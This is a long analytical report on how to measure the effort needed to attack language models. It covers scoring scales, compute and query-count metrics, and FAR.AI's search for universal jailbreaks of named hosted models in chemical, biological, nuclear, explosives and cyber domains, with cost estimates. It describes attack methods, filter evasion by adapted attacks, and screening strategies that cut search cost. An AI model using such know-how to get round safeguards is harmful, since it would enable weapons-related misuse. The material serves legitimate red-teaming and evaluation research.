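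An attack tree compares different routes to the same goal. Schneier puts the attacker's goal at the root and the ways of achieving it on the branches. Some branches are alternatives, and others are steps that the attacker must complete together. If each step has a cost, an engineer can calculate the cost of the cheapest attack by taking the lowest cost among alternatives and adding up the costs of steps that must be completed together.

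Suppose a thief wants to spend money with somebody else's bank card and, using invented figures, can steal the card for $100. The thief could then watch the owner enter the PIN for another $50, or extract the key from the chip for another $50,000. The cheapest route costs $150. Making the key twice as hard to extract would improve the chip's attack potential rating but wouldn't stop this thief. Neither attack potential nor CVSS shows that an easier route remains, because they rate one attack or one vulnerability at a time.

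The values in an attack tree can be costs, but a patent that Schneier filed in 1996 also allows for time, probability or a simple judgement of whether a step is feasible. The right choice depends on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on securing servers, notes that its cost estimates assume an attacker who hires other people. Time may be a better measure for a skilled attacker who works alone, so the extract recommends drawing a tree for each realistic type of attacker.

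RAND rates the attacker instead of the attack. Its 2024 study on protecting model weights from theft defines five levels of operational capacity, each with a rough upper limit on people, time and money.

| Level | Type of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
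| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state cyber agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

These levels use ordinary units and account for what attackers already have, such as hacking infrastructure or a job at the target company, so the attacker is easier to picture than with a total of 15 points. But the levels don't show how hard any particular attack is, so RAND needed experts to judge which thefts each type of attacker could manage. The levels also group together attackers with different advantages. An insider with no money is at the same level as a ten-person criminal group with a million dollars, even though different defences would stop them.

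### Applying the scales to language models

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether existing scales could distinguish between attacks on language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including jailbreaks, data poisoning and model stealing. They then scored each attack on CVSS and three other scales:

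- DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, the number of affected users and discoverability;
- the OWASP Risk Rating, which combines the likelihood of an attack with its impact;
- SSVC, which uses categories, such as whether anyone is already exploiting a vulnerability, to decide how urgently to respond.

The scores varied little between attacks. The researchers concluded that many of the factors don't suit attacks on language models, especially those that depend on a specific context or allow only a few fixed values, as in CVSS. More general factors separated the attacks better.

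This explanation is plausible because the older scales mainly describe technical failures, such as stolen data or a service that stops working. A jailbreak causes neither, since the system keeps running and produces text its developer wanted it to withhold. The exploitability metrics in CVSS also give almost the same result for every jailbreak of a public chatbot, because the attacker works over the network, needs at most an ordinary account and doesn't need a victim to do anything. A prompt copied from a forum and a jailbreak that took specialists weeks to develop might differ only in attack complexity, which has just two values. Attack potential could separate them, since it counts time and expertise.

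The experiment is weaker evidence than its 56 attacks suggest. Three AI systems, including GPT-4o, scored the attacks, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the scores and reviewed the reasoning. Averaging can remove some of the variation the study was trying to measure. The researchers also checked their method on nine ordinary software vulnerabilities that had official scores. The AI scores matched the official ones on every CVSS metric for seven vulnerabilities, but on every SSVC factor for only one. Low variation also doesn't prove that a scale is bad, since some of the attacks may be about equally severe. Testing that would require an independent measure of how difficult or harmful each attack is, such as the hours people needed to carry it out.

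Mansour Bahar and Wazan called for new scales designed for language models, and jailbreaks now have severity scales that combine effort with harm.

### Is it arbitrary to add up the points?

A common objection to attack potential is that its levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no measured distance between them. The general table nevertheless adds 3 points for the step from proficient to expert skill, the same as for the step from one month of work to two. Common Criteria states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

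The choice of point values can change which attack is rated harder. Suppose one attack takes a layman two months and another takes an expert most of a day, both with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment. The general table gives the layman's attack 7 points and the expert's 6. The smart-card table gives the layman's attack 6 points for identification and the expert's 7. If the two attacks are equally easy to repeat, the tables rank them in opposite orders.

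Adding points also treats very different obstacles as interchangeable. An attack that takes a layman more than six months, with only public information and standard equipment, scores 19. So does an attack that takes a day but needs experts in several fields and the developer's most closely guarded information. A patient amateur could carry out only the first, while a group of experts with a source inside the company might find the second much easier.

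The usual reply is that evaluators don't need exact scores, because their decisions depend on broad bands. The two tables differ on the layman and the expert, but both attacks are in the lowest band in each. The PIN example is in the lowest band whether it scores 1 or 2. Bands are less reliable near a boundary. If the laboratory decided that the bank card attack needed only a proficient person, the attack's score would fall from 15 to 12, and the card would no longer pass an evaluation against Enhanced-Basic attackers. Under ENISA's rules, the laboratory has to justify its ratings, the developer can challenge them, and the certification body decides if they can't agree. This helps similar products get similar treatment, even if the points are partly a convention.

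CVSS shows that a scale can be consistent without adding up points for each factor. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the maintainers grouped the possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets and asked experts to compare them by severity. A lookup table then supplies the score. CERT/CC, a security coordination centre in the United States, publishes decision tables for CVSS 4.0 that give a band, such as "medium" or "high", instead of a number.

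Earlier versions of CVSS calculated scores with a formula. *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a draft report from NIST, the American standards institute, compared these scores with those from the closest scoring systems that fully matched recorded expert opinion. The average difference was 0.13 points on the ten-point scale, and the largest was 0.40. A formula can therefore reproduce expert judgement closely, but the experts may still be wrong about which vulnerabilities are hardest to exploit.

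Bands work well for decisions that don't depend on who the attacker is, such as whether to certify a product. They are less useful for deciding which attackers to worry about, because a patient amateur and a well-connected team of experts can fall in the same band. To support that decision, an evaluator has to report the score for each factor as well as the total.

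## In what units can an attacker's effort be measured?

Measuring an attacker's effort, instead of rating it in points, requires a unit of fixed size, such as an hour or a dollar. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, looked for one by borrowing from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by how long it runs before it fails. Running time is a poor measure of security, because a system that nobody attacks may go for years without a breach. They replaced time with the attacker's effort. If *E* is the effort needed for the next breach, a system's security is

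*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*),

the probability that it withstands an attack of effort *e*.

Littlewood and colleagues described effort as a mixture of money, elapsed time, experience and ability, but didn't say how to combine these into one number. A pilot experiment by Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993), examined that question among others. Expertise was so hard to include that they recruited attackers of similar ability. Julisch still found no basic unit of measurement in the field in *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications* (2009). Studies of language models mostly use one of five units.

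| Unit | What it captures | What it hides | When an evaluator can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing operations | All the work done by machines | Human work, access, the risk of being caught | When the size of every model involved is known |
| Calls to the target | Use of the attacked model, and exposure to its provider | Work done on other models or by hand | Always, by counting |
| Money | What the attacker pays to others | Unpaid work, skill, free or stolen resources | From bills or list prices |
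| Expert hours | Human work | How skilled the person is and which tools they have | Only by recording people at work |
| Training examples | The data a fine-tuning attack needs | The quality of the data, the size of the model, the work of writing the examples | By whoever runs the training, including a fine-tuning service |

### Computing operations

Running a language model consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding numbers. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token. A forward pass, in which the model processes text, therefore costs about

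*C* ≈ 2 × *N* × *L*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *L* the number of tokens. A backward pass, which computes gradients, costs about twice as much. Researchers call these operations FLOPs, for floating-point operations.

Suppose an attacker makes 500 tries of 1,000 tokens each on a model with 8 billion parameters. Each try takes 2 × 8 billion × 1,000, or 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup>, operations, so all 500 take 8 × 10<sup>15</sup>. A graphics processor that sustained 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would finish in 80 seconds. Fine-tuning the model with a single pass through 100 examples of 500 tokens each would take about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, including the forward and backward passes. Fine-tuning takes fewer operations, but it also requires access to the model's weights, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

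*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025; first posted in October 2024) compares jailbreaks by the total operations they use. The total covers every model that an attack runs, including any that rewrites prompts or judges answers. The paper also limits how unnatural a prompt can be, since some attacks add strings of gibberish that a provider could easily filter out.

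To measure unnaturalness, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a collection of a trillion tokens. For a window of eight tokens, the perplexity is

PPL = (∏ 1 / *P*(*w*<sub>*n*</sub> | *w*<sub>*n*−1</sub>))<sup>1/7</sup>,

where the product runs over the seven pairs and *P* is the probability of a token given the one before it. Rare pairs raise the perplexity. The limit was 38,276, which 99.9% of ordinary passages met. It suits English better than some other languages, since it rejected 0.3% of the harmful test requests in English but 69% of their Finnish translations.

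Boreiko and colleagues tried five attacks on ten open-weight models with 300 harmful requests. The table gives average success rates without the limit, with the limit, and with the limit after the researchers adapted each attack to it.

| Attack | No limit | Limit | Limit, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random search) | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG (search using gradients) | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
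| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR (rewriting by a second model) | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The two strongest attacks at first ranked last under the limit, but adapting them restored the original order. PRS also did best for a given amount of computing. Had the filter been applied without letting attackers respond to it, the attacks that produce natural text would have appeared the most dangerous.

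The researchers then replaced their word-pair filter with one that uses the target model to calculate perplexity. In a smaller test on Llama 2 7B, adapted PRS succeeded on 62% of requests against either filter, but the median computation required rose from 5.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> to 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. Boreiko and colleagues regard this extra protection as false security, because the attack still works with enough computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view, arguing that making attacks expensive could protect a model as well as making them fail, since real attackers have limited budgets. Which view is right depends on how much computation the defence adds. At 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the stronger filter lengthens the attack from about 9 minutes to 39, which would deter few people who already had the weights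 and a suitable machine.

Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average number of operations used so far. This risk-compute curve is close to Littlewood's idea, with operations as the unit of effort, because it shows the probability that an attack has succeeded by each level of computation. They summarise the curve by the computation needed to succeed on half the requests and by the average increase in risk per operation. They tested ten models with GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, a set of eight fixed prompt templates, and stopped each attack after ten steps.

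On Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR succeeded on 97% of the requests, JailBroken on 94% and GCG on 73%. JailBroken needed the least computing to reach a 50% success rate, at 22.8 trillion operations, followed by PAIR with 38.9 trillion and GCG with 399.7 trillion. On the base version of Tulu 3, before any safety training, all three attacks succeeded on every request, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computing as JailBroken to reach 50%.

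The exact totals are hard to reconcile with the paper's formula. The judge model had 8 billion parameters and read about 1,800 tokens or more per judgement, so a single judgement should take about 29 trillion operations, which is more than the average total for JailBroken on Qwen2.5 7B. The finding that GCG uses the most computation is more reliable, because GCG tests 128 candidate strings at every step.

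GCG beat PAIR in Boreiko's comparison and lost to it in Ehghaghi's, even though both teams counted operations. One likely reason is that Boreiko's team let each attack run until it met its own stopping rule, while Ehghaghi's team ran GCG for ten steps, which is short for that attack. The ranking can therefore depend as much on the budget as on the unit.

An operation count doesn't depend on which processor the attacker uses, but it can make large models look safer than they are. GCG needed 20 times as much computing to succeed on half the requests against Qwen2.5 7B as against the 0.5B version, partly because a larger model takes more operations to process each token. The formula also can't be applied to most hosted models, because their providers don't publish the number of parameters.

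### Calls to the target

Anyone can count calls to a model, even one whose size is secret. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses calls to compare attacks that have no access to a model's internals. Every such attack has to call the target, but only some also use a second model. An attacker can also run out of calls, because providers limit how many a customer can make and may suspend an account that sends harmful requests.

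He and colleagues gave 11 attacks the same budget of up to 100 calls per request. They counted every response the target generated, including refusals and responses used for practice, and stopped at the first success. They counted calls to the attacker's own model separately.

The ranking of the attacks depended on the number of calls. TAP uses a second model to develop a branching set of prompts, while best-of-N tries random variations of the request. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP had the higher success rate after five calls (60.5% against 43.5%), but best-of-N had the higher rate after 100 (96.0% against 91.5%). TAP would be the better choice for someone who expects a ban after a few refusals, and best-of-N for someone with many accounts.

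It also depended on whether calls to the attacker's own model were counted. ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and places it inside another task, had the highest average success rate, at 98.7%, and needed only 3.9 target calls per request. But it may call the attacker's model several times before it contacts the target once. In a later test with a budget of 20 target calls, ReNeLLM made an average of 18.7 calls to the attacker's model per request, while Best-of-N made none.

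Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, combine calls and success in one score. A success on the first call counts as 1, and a success after *K* further calls, out of a maximum of *N*, counts as

1 − 0.2 × (*K*/*N*)<sup>2</sup>.

The deduction stands for the chance that the provider notices the attack. On Mistral 7B, it lowered PAIR from 31% to 24.8%, just below a single-call attack that stayed at 25%. This ranking depends on the factor 0.2, which isn't based on any measured detection rate. With 0.1, PAIR would have stayed ahead. Menon and Cheng apply the same deduction to GCG, which is less convincing, because no provider is involved when an attacker runs GCG on downloaded weights.

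Counting calls also leaves out work that attackers do elsewhere. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to find strings on the small Qwen2.5 0.5B, then tried them on Qwen3 8B, where they worked on 15% of the requests. The target's provider would have seen only the final attempts. Call counts also leave out some of the work in activation steering. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026) reports a steering attack that needed about two ordinary queries per success but ran the model internally another 32 times.

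An average number of calls can also hide a few very difficult requests. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), an attack on MiMo-7B-RL needed an average of 16.9 rounds to succeed, but 926 on the hardest request. A test limited to far fewer rounds would have classed that request as safe. Longer searches seem to gain less on recent hosted models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that 247 of TAP's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step and few came after the third. These were successes on individual requests, not universal jailbreaks.

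### The look-up problem

A person who copies a working jailbreak from a website does no searching. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a table of ready-made jailbreaks would therefore count as an attack that requires zero operations. Counting calls hardly helps, since the copied prompt needs only one. Both units measure only the current attacker's run and leave out the work of whoever found the jailbreak.

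The problem affects their own comparison, because PRS and AutoDAN start from human-written prompts. PRS may still be the strongest of the five attacks, but its operation count covers only part of the effort that went into developing it. The same applies to JailBroken's templates in Ehghaghi's study and to the hand-written attacks in He's.

Boreiko and colleagues reply that ready-made prompts are worth little, because developers will probably protect newer models against them. Results reported by He partly support this. CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates published in 2024, succeeded on between 83.5% and 96.0% of requests to five older models. In a second test, with different requests and a different judge, its success rate was 33% on GPT-5 and 11% on both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 86% and 76% on the two open-weight gpt-oss models. Those two models were also in the first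 test, and people can keep running them unpatched.

Littlewood and colleagues noted that one attacker can benefit from another's effort. Someone who has tried most of a system's possible passwords without success has learned something that a second attacker might buy. They also observed that some weaknesses, once exploited, allow many more breaches with little effort. An evaluator can therefore report the effort needed to discover an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it, as smart-card laboratories do. However, the discovery effort is often unknown, because people who post jailbreaks rarely record how long they spent on them.

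### Money and hours

Effort can be measured in money, but most published figures cover only the bill for running models. *The Trojan Example* (2025) estimates that one attempt at its attack, with five rounds of rewriting and querying, costs about 1.9 cents at list prices. Queries to the target, GPT-4o, make up 97% of this. The estimate excludes the labor of the researchers who designed the attack. The bill also depends on how the attacker works. FAR.AI's dollar figures, for example, assume someone who tests candidates one at a time and abandons poor ones early.

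Some researchers count tokens, a measure that doesn't change when a provider changes its prices. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) adds up the input and output tokens of every model an attack uses. For models that hide their reasoning, it has to rely on the provider's usage reports. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) plots success against tokens and finds that PAIR uses far more tokens than some other attacks with competitive success rates.

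Hours measure the human work that bills and token counts don't include. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a test of Anthropic's filters, gives its scale in the title as "thousands of hours of red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). But one person may achieve far more in an hour than another, so the total means little without some measure of skill.

### Why skill resists measurement

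Researchers rely on proxies for skill because attackers don't use it up and evaluators can't infer it from a record of the attack. The same expert can carry out ten attacks and be better at the eleventh, and a short successful prompt may come from long experience, a lucky guess or a copied file.

One proxy for effort is the number of hours a person takes to succeed. It fits the idea of effort well, but it depends on luck and persistence as well as skill, and it can't be measured exactly for people who never succeed. If a participant gives up after 20 hours, the evaluator knows only that this person would have needed more than 20.

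Another approach is to compare novices with experts. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) divided 92 participants this way and let half of each group use ChatGPT to write their prompts. This design can test whether a tool can substitute for experience, but the comparison depends on how researchers decide who is an expert. *Constitutional Classifiers* asked applicants to describe themselves as new to jailbreaking, part-time or hobbyist, or full-time bug bounty hunters. These categories are easy to apply, but they are based on how much time people say they spend on the activity, and some full-time hunters may be less skilled than a gifted hobbyist.

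Skill also varies widely within any open group. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) compared people with an automated search on 29 tasks that involved hijacking an AI agent through text it read while working. At least one person succeeded on every task, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries per task. But of the three people who tried all 29 tasks, only one beat the search, with 75%. The group's combined result is therefore a poor guide to what any single attacker could do, and averaging the participants would not show what a determined expert could do. Counting attempts doesn't make the comparison between people and programs fair, because a person writes prompts slowly and a program can produce hundreds.

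The third proxy is whether an attack uses public tools or requires original work. Experiments in the 1990s, in which undergraduates attacked a network of computers, support this proxy. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) used data from these and similar experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. They first learn about the system and rarely succeed. They then try known attacks, with much more success. When those run out, they have to invent new ones, which seldom work. A second-phase attack requires only enough skill to find and run a tool, while a third-phase attack requires someone who can do research.

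An evaluator can often apply this proxy without recruiting anyone, by checking whether published code carries out the attack. Because the result changes as soon as someone releases such code, the proxy reflects the effort needed to reuse an attack rather than to discover it.

### Converting everything into dollars

Ehghaghi and colleagues note that operations can be converted into dollars using a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract. That works for computing, but including human work requires an hourly rate, and the right rate depends on the attacker.

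Suppose one attack takes 8 hours of skilled work and $20 of computing, and another takes half an hour and $400. For a criminal group that pays a specialist $100 an hour, the first costs $820 and the second $450. A skilled hobbyist who counts the time as free would pay $20 for the first and $400 for the second. The second attack is cheaper only if an hour of work is valued at more than about $51. Neither calculation applies to a person who lacks the skill and doesn't know anybody to hire.

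Access and risk are even harder to express in dollars. A hobbyist whose account is suspended may lose a few minutes, but a suspension could expose a criminal to the police. Littlewood and colleagues treat detection as a negative reward and observe that the same breach is worth different amounts to different attackers. A single dollar figure therefore depends on the evaluator's assumptions about the attacker, and the evaluator should report the assumed hourly rate, skills and fear of being caught with it.

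Some comparisons don't require converting between units. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the effort per success in whatever unit the test used, then divides the figure for a protected model by the figure for the same model without the protection. If a success takes 40 calls with a filter and 8 without, the filter has multiplied the effort in calls by five. The filter might still add no expert hours if a program makes the extra calls.

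He and colleagues count target calls and attacker calls separately, and treat one attack as better only if it needs no more of either and less of at least one. Evaluators could extend this rule to hours, money and access. The extended rule would leave many pairs of attacks unranked, including the two in the dollar example, but the rankings it did produce would hold at any hourly rate.

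## What does it cost to jailbreak a model through prompts?

In July 2026, FAR.AI could find a universal jailbreak for one leading hosted model for about $58. The same search found none for two others, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one, if it existed, would cost more than $14,000. These figures cover only the cost of running the models. Evidence on how much time people need is more limited. Reported times range from 15 minutes for reusing a published jailbreak on a weakly defended model to several hours for government specialists attacking a better-defended one.

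### How FAR.AI searched

Most of the 67 techniques in FAR.AI's toolkit come from research papers, code repositories and online jailbreaking communities. Timm and colleagues calculate that the techniques combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team sent all 1,500 to Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the providers' APIs, so each attempt also had to get past any filters the provider ran.

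The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half openly stated a harmful purpose. The other half, which outside specialists reviewed, asked for technical details that have little legitimate use regardless of wording. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to succeed on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests, and therefore on at least half of each kind.

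Trying every jailbreak on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts. FAR.AI instead tested the candidates in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Every candidate faced 8 requests and had to succeed on 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on 12.
3. The remaining candidates faced all 72 requests and had to succeed on 54.

This saved most of the work, because the first stage took only 240,000 attempts. It also rejected few good jailbreaks. If attempts are independent, the first stage has about a 3% chance of rejecting a jailbreak that works 75% of the time and about a 6% chance of passing one that works 20% of the time.

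A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each response on whether it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. To check these scores, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 responses by hand. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, but it missed 23.6% of the successes.

Because the judge missed some successes, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. If the judge made mistakes at the same rate for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. FAR.AI therefore probably missed some universal jailbreaks and overestimated the cost of finding one.

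### What the search found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Repeating a request without a jailbreak was much less effective. When Timm and colleagues sent each of the 360 requests ten times this way, Grok 4.5 gave harmful help at least once on 15 of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none.

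FAR.AI also tested three slightly older models. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In biology, it found ten for Grok 4.3, all among the expert's candidates, and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

No current model had a universal jailbreak in biology, perhaps partly because the judge missed a third of the real successes in that domain. At that rate, even a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%. But the judge can't have missed successes evenly across all jailbreaks, because FAR.AI found the ten for Grok 4.3.

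Filters probably explain more of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's interface blocked at least 97% of plain biological requests before the model began to answer, but at most 3% in any other domain. Grok 4.5's interface blocked over 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and less than 9% elsewhere. But these filters can't be the whole explanation for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol's interface blocked fewer than 3% of plain chemical requests in advance, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in chemistry. Either the model refused, or the provider stopped the answer later.

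*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. That conflicts with the detailed results, which give a cost of over $14,000 for biology.

### From an average to an attacker's bill

The $58 is an average, calculated by dividing the money spent on random search against Grok 4.5 by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI must therefore have spent about $3,700 on that search, and about $5,000 on the one against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. The average also counts each jailbreak as a separate weakness, even if all 63 are variations on one idea.

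Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who works through the candidates one at a time. This attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests, drops it if it succeeds on fewer than 4, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

cost = *c* × [*K*<sub>1</sub> + *s*(*K* − *K*<sub>1</sub>)] × (*V* ÷ *W*) × *D*.

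Here *c* is the average price of an attempt, *K*<sub>1</sub> is the number of screening requests (8), *K* is the number of confirmation requests (103), and *s* is the share of candidates that pass the screen. *V* is the number of candidates and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker works through *V* ÷ *W* candidates to find one that passes both. *D* corrects for near-duplicates.

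Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, a tenth of the candidates pass the screen, and 50 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per candidate and tries 20 candidates, for a total of 350 attempts, or $35 before the correction.

The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation. With 103 requests, the attacker has at most about a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is 75%, and an 80% chance of accepting one whose rate is 85%. An attacker who needed less certainty could send far fewer requests.

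Timm and colleagues find near-duplicates by dividing the number of techniques two jailbreaks share by the number that appear in either, ignoring any technique common to all the candidates. If ten equally reliable jailbreaks each have an overlap of 0.5 with every other, they count as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 separate jailbreaks. *D* is then 10 ÷ 1.8, or about 5.5, and the estimated cost rises by that factor.

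It's debatable whether an estimate of an attacker's costs should include this correction. If 50 of 1,000 candidates work and the attacker tries them in random order, the first success comes after about 20 tries on average, whether or not the 50 are similar. Similarity matters more to the provider, who may be able to block all 50 with one fix, and to an attacker whose toolkit lacks the technique the 50 share.

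The table gives the second set of estimates, along with the cost for an attacker who skips the screen and tests every candidate on all 103 requests.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screen | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
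| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Dropping bad candidates early cuts the cost of the search by a factor of about 5 to 11. The estimated cost also depends on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement gives an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, which it calls the model's weakest. But in the second set of estimates, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains where FAR.AI found any jailbreaks.

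The order of the models by cost is much more stable than the costs themselves. Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the score needed to pass it, the threshold for a universal jailbreak and the certainty required. Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to jailbreak at every setting, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the size of the screen moved Grok 4.5's median cost across the five domains between $122 and $925, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's between $285 and $3,300.

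The estimated cost in this exercise fell as the threshold for a universal jailbreak rose from 60% to 90%, even though fewer jailbreaks meet a higher threshold. Timm and colleagues attribute this partly to statistics, because confirming a very high success rate takes fewer requests. Much of the estimated cost therefore goes toward confirming the success rate, which an attacker may not want to pay for.

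### What a search that finds nothing can prove

If testers find no universal jailbreaks, they can't estimate the cost of one by dividing the money spent by the number found. Timm and colleagues instead use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If a share *p* of all possible candidates are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random candidates include none is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 1,000. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 candidates would work, which means an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average.

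FAR.AI converts this into a minimum cost of about $14,200, but that figure is hard to reproduce. Under the formula, the minimum should depend on each model's price per attempt and the size of the screen, yet FAR.AI gives the same figure for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two weaker models in biology. It also rises only from $13,900 to $14,200 when the screen grows from 1 request to 30. The figure is best read as a rough minimum common to the models, not as the price of breaking any particular one.

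The minimum cost is also an average, and it assumes one way of searching. A lucky attacker could find a rare jailbreak on the tenth candidate, and someone with a technique outside the toolkit could find one for much less than the minimum. An attacker who relied only on the toolkit might never succeed, however much they spent.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses, because running such a search for every candidate and request would have cost too much. An attacker who wants a single answer needs far fewer searches. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, where fixed jailbreaks tend to stop improving. One adaptive attack, TAP, has already worked on many individual requests to Claude Fable 5.

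### What expertise adds

An attacker choosing at random from FAR.AI's toolkit would need to try an average of about 16 candidates to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the expert's candidates, the averages fall to 1.3 and 2.2. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains.

The expert mostly chose better combinations and did not uncover new kinds of weakness. The random and expert candidates had very similar patterns of success across the ten pairings of these two models with the five domains (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order). The expert repeatedly used a small group of reliable techniques and left out those that rarely helped. The expert did not tailor the candidates to any model, so a person who concentrated on one target might do better still.

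An expert's help with Grok 4.5 saves less than $58 in computing for someone who has the toolkit and needs only one jailbreak. Expertise might be worth far more against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only if it included skills this test did not measure, such as inventing a technique or adapting to a model's replies.

The comparison also rests on one person's choices. Another expert might have chosen a better or worse set.

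### Why the prices are relative

Timm and colleagues describe their figures as a relative measure of difficulty for anyone who doesn't have their tools. The figures leave out the work of collecting and adapting the techniques, writing the software that combines them, and building a judge that can recognise a useful answer. FAR.AI's announcement suggests that a person could find the building blocks of some of the successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching online, but turning them into an automated search would take longer.

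The ratio between two models' costs also depends on these missing costs. Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $278 to jailbreak and Grok 4.5 costs $58, a ratio of 4.8. If an attacker also had to pay $100 for an hour's work on either model, the totals would be $378 and $158, and the ratio would fall to 2.4. Gemini would still cost more to jailbreak, but it would be wrong to call it "five times harder" to break.

A real attacker would have difficulty reproducing the judge. FAR.AI built the judge's marking lists using answers to its harmful requests from a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. An attacker who already had those answers would have less reason to jailbreak Grok 4.5, and one without them would need to check Grok's responses by hand, which takes time and knowledge of the subject.

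FAR.AI uses the test to support its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The recommended defences include separate filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations, and tests of combined techniques. Other developers already use such defences.

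A low price is strong evidence that a model fails this standard, because the attacks that broke it are public and competitors have stopped them. A high price is weaker evidence that a model is secure. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could run millions of these combinations to collect data for improving their safeguards, but a model trained on that data might resist the listed techniques without becoming much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI will therefore have to keep revising the list for the test to stay informative.

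### Later models

OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since July. Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, covers several of these models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but the tracker measures the chance that a single attempt succeeds, not the cost of a universal jailbreak. With GPT-6.2 Astra, attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. With Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

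If every attempt on a given model had the same chance of success, an attacker asking about chemical weapons would need about 71 attempts on average to succeed with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 18 with Gemini 4 Neon.

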